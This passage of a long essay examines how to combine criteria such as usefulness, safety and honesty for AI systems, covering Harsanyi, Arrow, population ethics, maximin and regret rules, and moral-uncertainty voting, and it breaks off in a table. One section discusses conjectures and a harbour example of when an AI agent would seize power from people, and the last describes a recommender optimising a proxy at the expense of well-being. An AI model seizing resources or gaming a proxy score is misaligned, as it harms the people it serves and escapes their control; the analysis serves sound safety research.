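Suppose the reservoir affects only two people, a farmer who needs water and a householder who wants cheap electricity. In its modern form, the theorem has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is that the council's ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them. The third is that the council ranks one lottery above another if it is at least as good for both people and better for one of them. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. If all three hold, the council must rank plans by a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

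Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Put each person's utility on a scale from 0 for their worst result to 1 for their best, and let the council's scale run from 0 when both people get their worst result to 1 when both get their best. Suppose a plan gives the farmer 0.5 and the householder 0.8, and compare two lotteries:

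- an even chance of this plan or of 0 for both people
- an even chance of 0.5 for the farmer and 0 for the householder, or of 0 for the farmer and 0.8 for the householder

The farmer has an even chance of 0.5 or 0 in both lotteries, and the householder has an even chance of 0.8 or 0 in both. Neither person has a reason to prefer one lottery to the other, so the council must rank the lotteries as equally good. The value of the whole plan therefore equals the value of the farmer's 0.5 alone plus the value of the householder's 0.8 alone.

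Suppose the council gives a value of 0.6 to the farmer's best result combined with the householder's worst, and 0.4 to the reverse. To the farmer, a result with a utility of 0.5 is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best result, so the council must value that result at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The householder's part is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the plan is worth 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62.

The council chose the weights 0.6 and 0.4; the theorem doesn't determine them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome stays equally good if two people swap levels of well-being. This principle makes sense only if someone can compare the farmer's well-being with the householder's. Harsanyi thought that a rational council would have to act as if it could make such comparisons, just as a rational gambler acts as if they had a probability of winning for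 every horse.

In his second argument, an impartial observer picks a plan while having an equal chance of becoming anyone it affects. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the plan with the highest average utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that observers may differ in their attitude to risk, which would give as many social rankings as observers. The philosopher John Rawls concluded that people in a similar state of ignorance would protect whoever ended up worst off.

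The proof would also work with usefulness and safety in place of the farmer and the householder. A designer would then have to be indifferent between an even chance of an answer marked (9, 9) or (0, 0) and an even chance of one marked (9, 0) or (0, 9). Many designers would prefer the first lottery because half of its answers are good. I think they would be right, and that the Pareto principle is much weaker here than it is for people. The principle is plausible for the farmer, who is affected by the result, but safety has no interests of its own, so a designer may reasonably care how the two marks combine in each answer.

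### What the numbers measure

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's proof but not his use of it to support utilitarianism. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, but the utilities in the theorem only describe which gambles a person would accept. Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with a case in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their utilities add up to about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but a council that ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities prefers the equal one. Such a council is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises without being utilitarian.

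Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, thought that even adding utilities was only a convenient way to represent the ranking. If we replace every utility *u* with 2 to the power *u*, each person still ranks outcomes in the same order, but the council now has to multiply the new numbers to get the ranking it got by adding the old ones.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close the gap. They start with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises. They then prove that the well-being numbers must also be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that anyone who accepts the premises must use a weighted sum of them. The proof depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries,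 however. No such extension exists in the square-root case, so a person who finds that case possible will reject the assumption.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) argues that the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, she thinks, nobody had defined what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height, surface area or volume.

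Whichever side is right, Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Suppose a designer gives everyone's well-being equal weight and would refuse, on a user's behalf, a gamble with equal chances of doubling the user's well-being and losing all of it. If the designer accepts Harsanyi's premises, they should also prefer an equal distribution of well-being between two users to an unequal one with the same total.

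### Fair chances and conflicting beliefs

The economist Peter Diamond rejected one of the premises, the independence axiom for social choices. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. It can give the dose to the first patient or toss a coin. With equal weights, both policies have the same expected total, so Harsanyi's council is indifferent. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives both patients a fair chance. But if treating the first patient is exactly as good as treating the second, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either. Anyone who agrees with Diamond and describes the outcomes only by who gets the dose has to give up independence for social choices.

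In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), Harsanyi argued that the axioms of rational choice are inescapable for policy decisions. He thought that people who found his formula too indifferent to equality should drop the premise that only individual welfare counts, rather than reject these axioms.

Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "the first patient wins a fair draw" differs from "the hospital picks the first patient". *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) accepts that Diamond's view needs careful descriptions of this kind, but notes that this does not settle which descriptions to use or whether they avoid contradictions. Another drawback is that independence rules out very little if a designer may count any feature of the procedure as part of the outcome.

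Mongin and Pivato emphasise a different problem, which arises when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose the farmer thinks a wet year is 80% likely and the householder thinks a dry year is 80% likely. A risky plan gives the farmer 1 and the householder 0 in a wet year, and the reverse in a dry one. A safe plan gives each of them 0.6 in any year. Each expects 0.8 from the risky plan, so both prefer it. Yet the risky plan's total is 1 whatever the weather, and the safe plan's is 1.2.

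The council therefore can't both follow the unanimous preference and maximise total welfare. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the conflict by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities, as they might at a roulette table. People who disagree about what an AI system will do, like the farmer and the householder, use different probabilities.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Harsanyi's council needs to know how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a group can do with only its members' rankings. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for the group, and he set three further conditions:

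- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with two or more members and at least three options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

The theorem applies equally to criteria that rank options but don't measure the distance between them. Suppose an assistant has drafted three answers, X, Y and Z:

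| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | X | Y | Z |
| Safety | Y | Z | X |
| Honesty | Z | X | Y |

Answer X beats Y on usefulness and honesty, Y beats Z on usefulness and safety, and Z beats X on safety and honesty. If an assistant prefers the answer that wins on most criteria, another answer will always beat the one it has chosen. Rankings of AI models that combine several benchmarks can have the same problem.

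Giving safety strict priority would break the cycle, but it would also make safety what Arrow called a dictator. That objection, though serious when the dictator is a voter, is much weaker when it is a criterion, because some designers want safety to prevail every time.

The second condition is also open to dispute. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea, blames it on the influence of logical positivism in economics, and denies that the theorem is a disturbing paradox. Arrow's conditions exclude information about strength of preference, and a designer who has such information can use it. Suppose a grader gives the three answers these marks:

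| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Honesty | Equal weights | Usefulness counts double | Honesty counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 25 |

The criteria rank the answers as before, but every column of totals now has a winner. The winner is Y, X or Z depending on the weights, so the designer avoids the cycle by setting an exchange rate between usefulness, safety and honesty. Marks would not have been enough without that exchange rate. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if people's utilities have meaningful sizes but nobody can compare one person's units with another's.

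### Comparisons without an exact exchange rate

Sen argued that different people's welfare can be compared roughly, even without an exact exchange rate. His example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing precisely how Nero's pleasure compares with other Romans' suffering.

Suppose one unit of the householder's welfare counts for between half and twice as much as one unit of the farmer's. A plan that gives the farmer 6 units and takes 2 from the householder raises the total by between 2 and 5 of the farmer's units, so it is an improvement throughout the range. A plan that gives the farmer 3 units and takes 2 from the householder could raise the total by 2 or lower it by 1, so Sen would leave it unranked. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options but not others, much like an individual's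 incomplete preferences.

Without any comparisons between people, the council could approve only plans that harm nobody. *What is the General Welfare* (Manski, 2025) recounts that economists in the 1930s and 1940s tried to work within this limit and found that it left most policy questions unanswered. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then suggested approving a policy if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. Cost-benefit analysts still apply this test by adding up how much everyone would pay for a change. This gives extra weight to rich people because they can pay more, even though economists had hoped to avoid weighing one person against another. The method can therefore favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

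Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the idea of a partial ordering to AI in *Aligned with Whom*. Their ideal benchmark is a complete social welfare function, which would score every outcome for society. They consider this unattainable in practice, so they would align AI systems with the more limited set of social preferences that people can establish. This aim is sensible, but choosing a narrow range of exchange rates is itself a moral judgment, and a wide range may leave the hard cases unranked.

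### When every complete ranking breaks a principle

Some philosophers doubt that any complete ranking of outcomes could be acceptable, even with perfect information about everyone's welfare. Their evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It shows that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unattractive conclusions:

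| Conclusion | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Repugnant | For any population of very happy people, a much larger one with lives barely worth living is better. |
| Sadistic | Adding a few people who suffer horribly can be better than adding many people with positive welfare. |
| Very anti-egalitarian | A population can be better than an equal one of the same size despite having lower total welfare, lower average welfare and less equality. |
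| Anti-dominance | A population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. |
| Anti-addition | Adding a group can make things worse when adding a larger and worse-off group would make them better. |
| Extreme priority | No number of excellent lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare. |

A second theorem by Arrhenius is easier to follow with numbers. Consider four populations:

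| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Q | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| R | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| S | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

Suppose we start with population P and get Q by making everyone in P happier and adding people with positive welfare. If such a change can't make things worse, Q is at least as good as P. R is more equal than Q, because the best off lose and the worst off gain. If equality can justify that loss when enough of the worst off gain, and we assume that 99,000 people are enough, R is at least as good as Q. S is better than R because everyone in S is happier. Together these three judgments make S better than P. But suppose P is a population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population of people with very low welfare. Everyone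 in S has very low welfare, so P is at least as good as S, which contradicts the judgment that S is better.

Any single score has to break one of the four principles. Total welfare ranks S above P, which breaks the last principle, and average welfare ranks P above Q, which breaks the first.

Eckersley responds by letting the ranking stay uncertain. One way to do this is with a partial ordering, which he proves must leave at least two of the principles uncertain. If it left open only whether P is at least as good as S, the other three principles would still make S better than P, so the comparison wouldn't be open. Leaving P unranked against Q as well removes the contradiction, but the ordering then no longer supports either of the principles that compare these pairs.

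The system still has to act. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he admits none is ideal. For instance, if the population is already P, doing nothing has the same result as ranking P first.

His other way is to assume that some complete ranking is correct and give each possible ranking a probability. No assignment of probabilities can guarantee that every principle holds. In a cycle of *n* principles, every complete ranking violates at least one, so the expected number of violations is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of the principles' probabilities of being violated, so at least one of those probabilities must be 1/*n* or more. With the four populations, some principle has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

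The three answers X, Y and Z reach this bound exactly. Suppose the rankings by usefulness, safety and honesty each have a 1/3 chance of being the correct one. Then X is better than Y with probability 2/3, and the same holds for Y over Z and Z over X, so each comparison has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. An assistant that always switched to the answer more likely to be better would keep cycling through the three. To avoid this, Eckersley proposes that the assistant take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here all three answers are equally likely to be best, so the assistant would ask for supervision.

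The bound applies to doubt about the principles and doesn't predict how often a system will do something terrible. It also doesn't require anyone to spread their doubt evenly. A committed believer in total welfare can give the last principle a 100% chance of being wrong and the others 0%, which also adds up to 1. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such confidence into a system while people disagree so much. That judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

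Most AI systems never choose between populations of different sizes. Eckersley's more realistic example is software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, and so affects how long people live and whether they have children. He expects similar conflicts among goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but proves nothing about them.

### Does certainty make an agent seize power?

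Eckersley also offers two unproven conjectures. The first is that powerful agents will try to disempower others in almost all cases if their goals are certain, open-ended and always reward having more. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain goals won't do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He supports the link between certainty and disempowering others with an analogy to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty.

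An example shows when the link holds. Suppose an agent can share a harbour with people, which is worth 6 points, or seize it and rebuild it for one of two possible goals. Seizing it is worth 10 points if the agent has picked the right goal and 0 if it hasn't. An agent that is certain of its goal will seize the harbour. One that gives each goal a 50% chance expects only 5 points from seizing it, so it will share. Seizing has the higher expected value only if the agent is more than 60% sure of its goal.

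Now suppose the harbour would be worth 10 points for either goal, as money or energy might be. The agent will seize it no matter how uncertain it is about which goal is right. Eckersley's exception might cover this case, since people who hold on to a generally useful resource could count as a threat to many goals. But researchers who worry about power-seeking agents often have such resources in mind, so the exception would remove much of the reassurance.

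Even an agent with no doubts would share the harbour if people did work there that it couldn't replace, making sharing worth 12 points. A powerful enough agent might not need their help, which is presumably why Eckersley limits the conjecture to powerful agents. Uncertainty about goals can restrain an agent when seizing power would commit it to one goal, or when people know something about the right goal that it doesn't. These examples give no reason to expect uncertainty alone to restrain an agent.

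### One number for a country's welfare

Governments and international organisations face a milder version of the same problem when they measure national welfare. Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index, which combines scores from 0 to 1 for health, education and income. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when it became the geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

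The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. A country that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3, while a country that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way. The new formula therefore penalises uneven development by limiting how far a high score can compensate for a low one. It still produces a single score, but the rate at which one score trades off against another now varies from country to country.

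The economist Martin Ravallion criticised those exchange rates, warning that a poor country's index could rise with a little economic growth even while life expectancy fell. The geometric mean was meant to stop income from compensating for poor health, but it made that compensation easier in the poorest countries. Suppose a country scores 0.5 for health and 0.1 for income. If its income score rises to 0.11, its health score can fall to about 0.455 without lowering the geometric mean. Under the old formula, health could have fallen only to 0.49. In a country that scores 0.5 for health and 0.9 for income, the same 0.01 rise in income makes up for a fall in health of only about 0.005.

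Ravallion also complained more broadly that the makers of composite indices often choose components and weights with little theory. Gross domestic product at least takes its weights from market prices, although prices leave out pollution and unpaid work. Readers of a composite index may also not realise which trade-offs its formula implies, even when the formula is public. He found the problem by calculating how much of one component would make up for a loss in another, and designers can check the score for an AI system in the same way.

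In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi favoured separate indicators over a single figure for current welfare and sustainability. It compared such a figure to a car gauge that combines speed and remaining fuel into one number. A driver needs to know both, because a low reading could mean that the car is moving slowly or that it is about to run out of fuel. The commission didn't reject indices altogether, and asked statistical offices to publish the data that people would need to build their own with different weights.

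## How to choose when the right weights are unknown

A person reading separate indicators can apply their own weights, but an AI system may have to act when nobody has set the weights and it has no one to ask. If the system can assign a probability to each possible set of weights, it can average over them. Designers with no basis for such probabilities need another rule.

### Discarding dominated options

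In the drain example, the assistant can safely discard D, which B dominates. Discarding dominated options requires no weights, but it often leaves many options. Suppose 1,000 options have random, independent marks for usefulness and safety, with no ties. If they are ranked from most to least useful, an option is undominated only if it is safer than every option ranked above it. The first option is always undominated, the second has a 1/2 chance of being undominated, and the third has a 1/3 chance. The expected number of undominated options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

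The expected number of undominated options rises to about 29 with three independent criteria, 76 with four, and 157 with five. It is higher when the criteria conflict, as usefulness and safety often do. Some undominated options may also be extreme. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2026) gives the example of two people dividing a stock of goods, where the undominated divisions usually include giving everything to one person.

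### Lowest score, largest regret and worst-case ratio

Maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, picks the option whose worst result is best. An answer's weighted sum always lies between its lowest and highest marks, so the lowest value it can take under any weights is its lowest mark. When the weights are unknown, maximin therefore picks the answer whose lowest mark is highest.

Leonard Savage's 1951 rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available at the same weight. If only usefulness matters, A scores 9 and B scores 5, so B's regret is 4. If only safety matters, C scores 9 and B's regret is again 4. B's regret is smaller at the weights in between, so its maximum regret is 4.

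Weber divides instead of subtracting. His performance index is the lowest share of the best available score that an option achieves at any weight.

| Answer | Lowest score | Largest regret | Lowest share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 2/9 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 2/9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |

All three rules choose B. They also rank D above A and C, although B dominates D.

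Weber's main theorem makes his index easy to calculate. The index is the smallest ratio, across the criteria, of the option's mark to the best available mark. B's marks are 5/9 of the best for both usefulness and safety, so its weighted sum is 5/9 of what an imaginary answer marked (9, 9) would score, whatever the weight. No real answer scores more than that imaginary one, so B always gets at least 5/9 of the best available score.

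The theorem requires that no mark is negative and that the best mark on each criterion is above zero. With *n* criteria, a designer has to solve *n* + 1 optimisation problems, one for each criterion to find its best mark and one more to find the option with the best index. Several options may tie for the best index, and some of these may be dominated. Weber avoids choosing a dominated option by giving a small weight to the average of the ratios. If that weight is 5%, the guaranteed share falls at most 5 percentage points below the highest possible.

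He compares the rules on five invented options with three criteria:

| Option | Scores | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret | Lowest share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 20, 16 | 20 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 2 | 7, 6, 32 | 15 | 6 | 28 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 60 | 21 | 1 | 23 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 22, 22, 16 | 20 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 12, 6, 36 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 27.3% |

Option 3 ranks first under both equal weights and regret, but it does very badly on two criteria. Options 1 and 4 tie for first under maximin. Weber recommends option 5, which ties with option 2 on the index but dominates it.

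The example shows how regret can favour one large number, but it gives little reason to prefer option 5. Option 4's guarantee is only 0.6 percentage points lower, and its ratios on the three criteria average 73%, compared with 46% for option 5. If the average had a weight of 5%, Weber's own formula would choose option 4.

In another illustration, three evaluators score four university lecturers on five criteria. The lecturer with the best index isn't first on any criterion but always gets at least 76% of the top score. Weber also suggests using the method for energy policy, medical treatments and company projects, and describes how it would apply, but doesn't report results from using it there. For energy policy, the criteria would be security of supply, affordability and environmental sustainability.

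### Changing the scales and the list of criteria

The three rules agree about the drain partly because usefulness and safety have similar marks. Small changes in how the grader records the marks can separate them:

| Change | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Smallest largest regret | Best worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or C | B | B | B |
| Divide every safety mark by 10 | A | C | A | B |
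| Add 10 to every usefulness mark | A or C | C | B | C |
| List usefulness twice | A | B | B | B |
| Add a faulty honesty grader that gives B 0 and the others 9 | A or C | D | D | D |

Dividing the safety marks by 10 makes every answer's safety mark lower than its usefulness mark. Maximin then depends only on safety and selects C. Safety has less influence on the regret rule, which selects A, because the largest possible regret about safety is now only 0.7 points. The ratio rule still selects B, since dividing a mark and the best mark by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Weber considers this independence from units a major advantage when criteria have different units.

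However, his rule depends on where each scale starts. If every usefulness mark rises by 10, C has 12/19 of the best usefulness, or 63%, and replaces B. Weber points out that adding a constant changes the ratios but not which option is best at any given weight. The rule therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as money or the number of people treated. It is less suitable for ratings from 1 to 7, where the zero is arbitrary.

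Listing usefulness twice gives it two-thirds of the weight in an equal-weight sum, so A then ranks first. The choice under the cautious rules stays the same, because duplicating a criterion never changes the worst result. A designer who notices the duplicate can halve the weight of each copy, but overlap between criteria such as "helpful" and "relevant" is harder to spot.

A faulty criterion does more damage under the cautious rules than under a sum. When the honesty grader wrongly gives B a 0, all three rules choose D, even though B is more useful and safer. A sum limits the damage because an error on one of three equally weighted criteria changes the average by only a third of the error. Designers who use a minimum need to trust every criterion in it.

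Regret and the ratio rule can also switch from one option to another when a third is added, even if the third isn't chosen. Suppose the assistant can send either B or a new answer marked 7 for usefulness and 4 for safety. Both rules choose the new answer. Adding a third answer, marked 0 for usefulness and 9 for safety, raises the best safety mark from 5 to 9, and both rules switch to B. Maximin chooses B with or without the third answer.

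### Softening the minimum

Maximin ignores everything except the worst criterion, so it will give up any amount of usefulness for a tiny gain in safety. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose a compromise between maximin and a sum. Their most successful rule, called SFELLA, transforms each criterion's value *x* before adding the results:

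f(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0, and f(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise.

Each additional point of gain counts for less than the one before, while each additional point of loss counts for more. A loss of 1 point on safety becomes −1.72, which a gain of about 4.6 points on usefulness offsets. A loss of 2 points becomes −6.39, and offsetting it takes a gain of about 594 points. The rule therefore lets gains make up for losses, but the gain required quickly becomes impractically large as the loss grows. The rule also depends heavily on the scale, since doubling every number can turn an acceptable trade into an unacceptable one.

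Smith and colleagues tested this function and three others on four small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a performance reward for completing a task and an alignment reward for avoiding side effects. In two puzzles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one, and in one of these the dropped bottle breaks. In another, the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. In the last, the agent can take a shortcut through doors but should close them behind it.

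The comparison was Vamplew and colleagues' thresholded rule, which first raises alignment to a set level and then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues ran each puzzle with its original rewards and with one of its two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, giving 36 versions.

After 5,000 training episodes, SFELLA and the thresholded rule performed almost equally well, but the agents differed in how many mistakes they made while learning. SFELLA had the higher average score during training in 23 of the 36 versions. With the original rewards in the breakable-bottle puzzle, it scored 5.57, compared with 2.55 for the thresholded rule.

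SFELLA performed well when the performance reward changed but less well when the alignment reward changed. When the alignment reward in the box puzzle was 100 times larger, SFELLA's score fell from 11.06 to 2.97, while the thresholded rule still scored 10.67. Smith and colleagues report no clear best performer. They judged every rule by a weighted sum in which a point of alignment counted as much as 10 to 50 points of performance. The results show how quickly each rule learned to satisfy one set of weights, so they are weak evidence about what to do when the weights are unknown.

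With dozens of criteria, strict maximin will also usually do nothing, because almost every action is worse than inaction on at least one of them. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suggest that the agent ask a person when its rule rejects the action with the highest plain sum, but this doesn't help when nobody is available.

### Letting ethical theories vote

Designers may have some idea how likely each ethical theory is to be right but not know how to compare the theories' scales. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, study this problem using the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and their deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

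Suppose five people are in danger and the agent gives each theory a credence (probability of being right) of 50%. If the deontological theory assigns diverting the trolley a value of −1, the credence-weighted sum is −1 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. If the theory assigns −10 instead, diverting scores −5.5 and the agent does nothing. Both values represent the same deontological preference, and the theory doesn't determine which is right.

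Ecoffet and Lehman propose that each theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale it uses to score actions. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions during an episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. For each theory, a policy learns to cast the votes that best serve that theory's goals.

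Tactical voting can make the result insensitive to the stakes. In a single trolley decision, both theories use their whole voting budget, so the one with the higher credence wins whether two or ten people are in danger. The method became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when a second dilemma followed the first, because a theory could save votes for a more important decision.

Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another dilemma, the agent could push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing was best under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing was best under the deontological theory. Diverting the trolley was nearly as good as pushing under the first theory and much better than pushing under the second. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never led the agent to divert the trolley.

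Variance voting avoids tactical voting. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average value of the available actions from the value of each action, then divides by the theory's typical spread of values across the situations it meets. It then adds up each action's scores across the theories, weighted by credence. This method responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were similar. It also never chooses a dominated action.

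But variance voting is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the spreads. If usefulness and safety were given equal credence in a vote on the drain answers, A and C would tie for first and B would never win. The method can choose the compromise in the trolley dilemma, diverting the trolley, because that option doesn't lie in a dent in the Pareto front.

The agent's choices can also change when an option that both theories rank last is added. Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button that harms a large number of people. The agent never pressed it, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley. The button's utilitarian value of −300 greatly increased the spread of that theory's values, which made the difference between its other options smaller by comparison.

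As a simplified example, suppose both theories have 50% credence, the agent makes one decision, and the number of people in danger is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley when more than about six people are in danger, but adding the button would raise that threshold to 32. Removing dominated options beforehand solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that solution to more complicated ones.

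The outcome can also depend on how designers count theories. Suppose deontology has 40% credence and utilitarianism 60%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting *v* votes uses *v*² of the budget. Deontology can cast √0.4 = 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 = 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If designers split deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, the two versions can cast a total of 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes and win, even though deontology's total credence is still 40%. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

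Picking one theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, also makes splitting irrelevant. But a theory with 0.1% credence that recommended pressing the doomsday button would then have a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 decisions.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, in very simple grid worlds, so their experiments illustrate how the methods can fail but don't measure how often they would.

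### Do the weights come back?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that any of these methods avoids putting values on a common scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some fundamental values have no common measure, and Spizzirri draws on him to argue that there are no correct weights to discover. A Pareto front represents such values better than a single score, but the system must still choose one policy from it. According to Spizzirri, that requires implicit weights, an arbitrary choice, or a human judgment on every decision.

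The claim about weights is wrong if taken literally, because maximin chooses B and no weighted sum of the marks does. After Weber's method has chosen an option, it produces weights that make every criterion contribute equally to that option's total. For B these weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but with them A and C score 5.5 each and B scores 5. Weber acknowledges that maximising the weighted sum with these weights may not select the same option.

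If the assistant can randomise and only its average results matter, Qiu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that any undominated policy fits some set of weights. But calculating those weights afterwards only describes the choice, which the assistant made without needing to know them.

Spizzirri's broader point is harder to answer, because maximin and Weber's rule both put the criteria on a common scale, even without weights. Maximin treats a usefulness mark of 5 as equivalent to a safety mark of 5, and Weber's rule treats 5/9 of the best usefulness as equivalent to 5/9 of the best safety. Anyone who follows Berlin could reject these comparisons for the same reason they reject weights. Designers who use these rules should therefore defend their scales as carefully as they would weights.

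Spizzirri also says that choosing arbitrarily abandons the claim that a system is aligned with human values, but this goes too far. An assistant that chooses at random between A, B and C still never sends D, and if usefulness and safety really have no common measure, none of the three is a mistake. People can also exercise judgment without approving every decision, by choosing a rule in advance and revising it when it works badly.

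That last condition matters to Spizzirri, whose main objection is to any specification that stops changing. For example, a system trained to be transparent, meaning to give clear explanations, might later become able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it really works. A cautious rule would protect against the wrong weight on "transparency" but not against this change in what the criterion needs to cover.

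### What each rule protects against and what it costs

Designers who can't compare the criteria at all can only rule out dominated options, which leaves A, B and C. If one point means the same on every criterion but the zero is arbitrary, minimising the largest regret is a reasonable choice. Weber's rule suits scales that have meaningful zeros but different units. Maximin needs both the zeros and the units to be comparable. Variance voting can handle arbitrary units and zeros, but it needs credences and a stable list of options.

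Partial knowledge of the weights can change the answer. Suppose the designer knows only that the weight on usefulness is between 0.4 and 0.8. Weber proves that checking the ends of such a range is enough. A gets at least 77% of the best available score and B at least 66%, so his rule selects A, as does the regret rule. Maximin still selects B, because B's constant score of 5 is slightly higher than A's lowest score of 4.8. The 7.6 that A would score at the top of the range has no effect on maximin's result. In an earlier article, Weber called this preoccupation with worst cases "tunnel vision".

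If every weight from 0 to 1 is in fact equally likely, B averages 5 points and A or C 5.5. Choosing B lowers the average score by 9% and raises the lowest possible score from 2 to 5. That seems worthwhile, but maximin can lower the average by much more. It ranks an answer scored (5, 5) above one scored (10, 4.9), which lowers the average by almost 2.5 points to raise the lowest possible score by 0.1. The regret rule and Weber's rule would both choose the second answer.

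The cost disappears if only average results across many users matter, because a coin flip between A and C averages 5.5 at every weight.

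## What happens when the measures are flawed or incomplete

The rules for choosing with unknown weights assume that the scores are correct and the list of criteria is complete. In practice, the scores may be wrong and the list may have gaps, whether designers combine the criteria into one number or keep them separate. Adding a criterion can fill a gap, but it doesn't fix a grader that gives wrong scores.

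### Attributes that the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies incomplete measures. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy score that depends on fewer than *L* attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that score.

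Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

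| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
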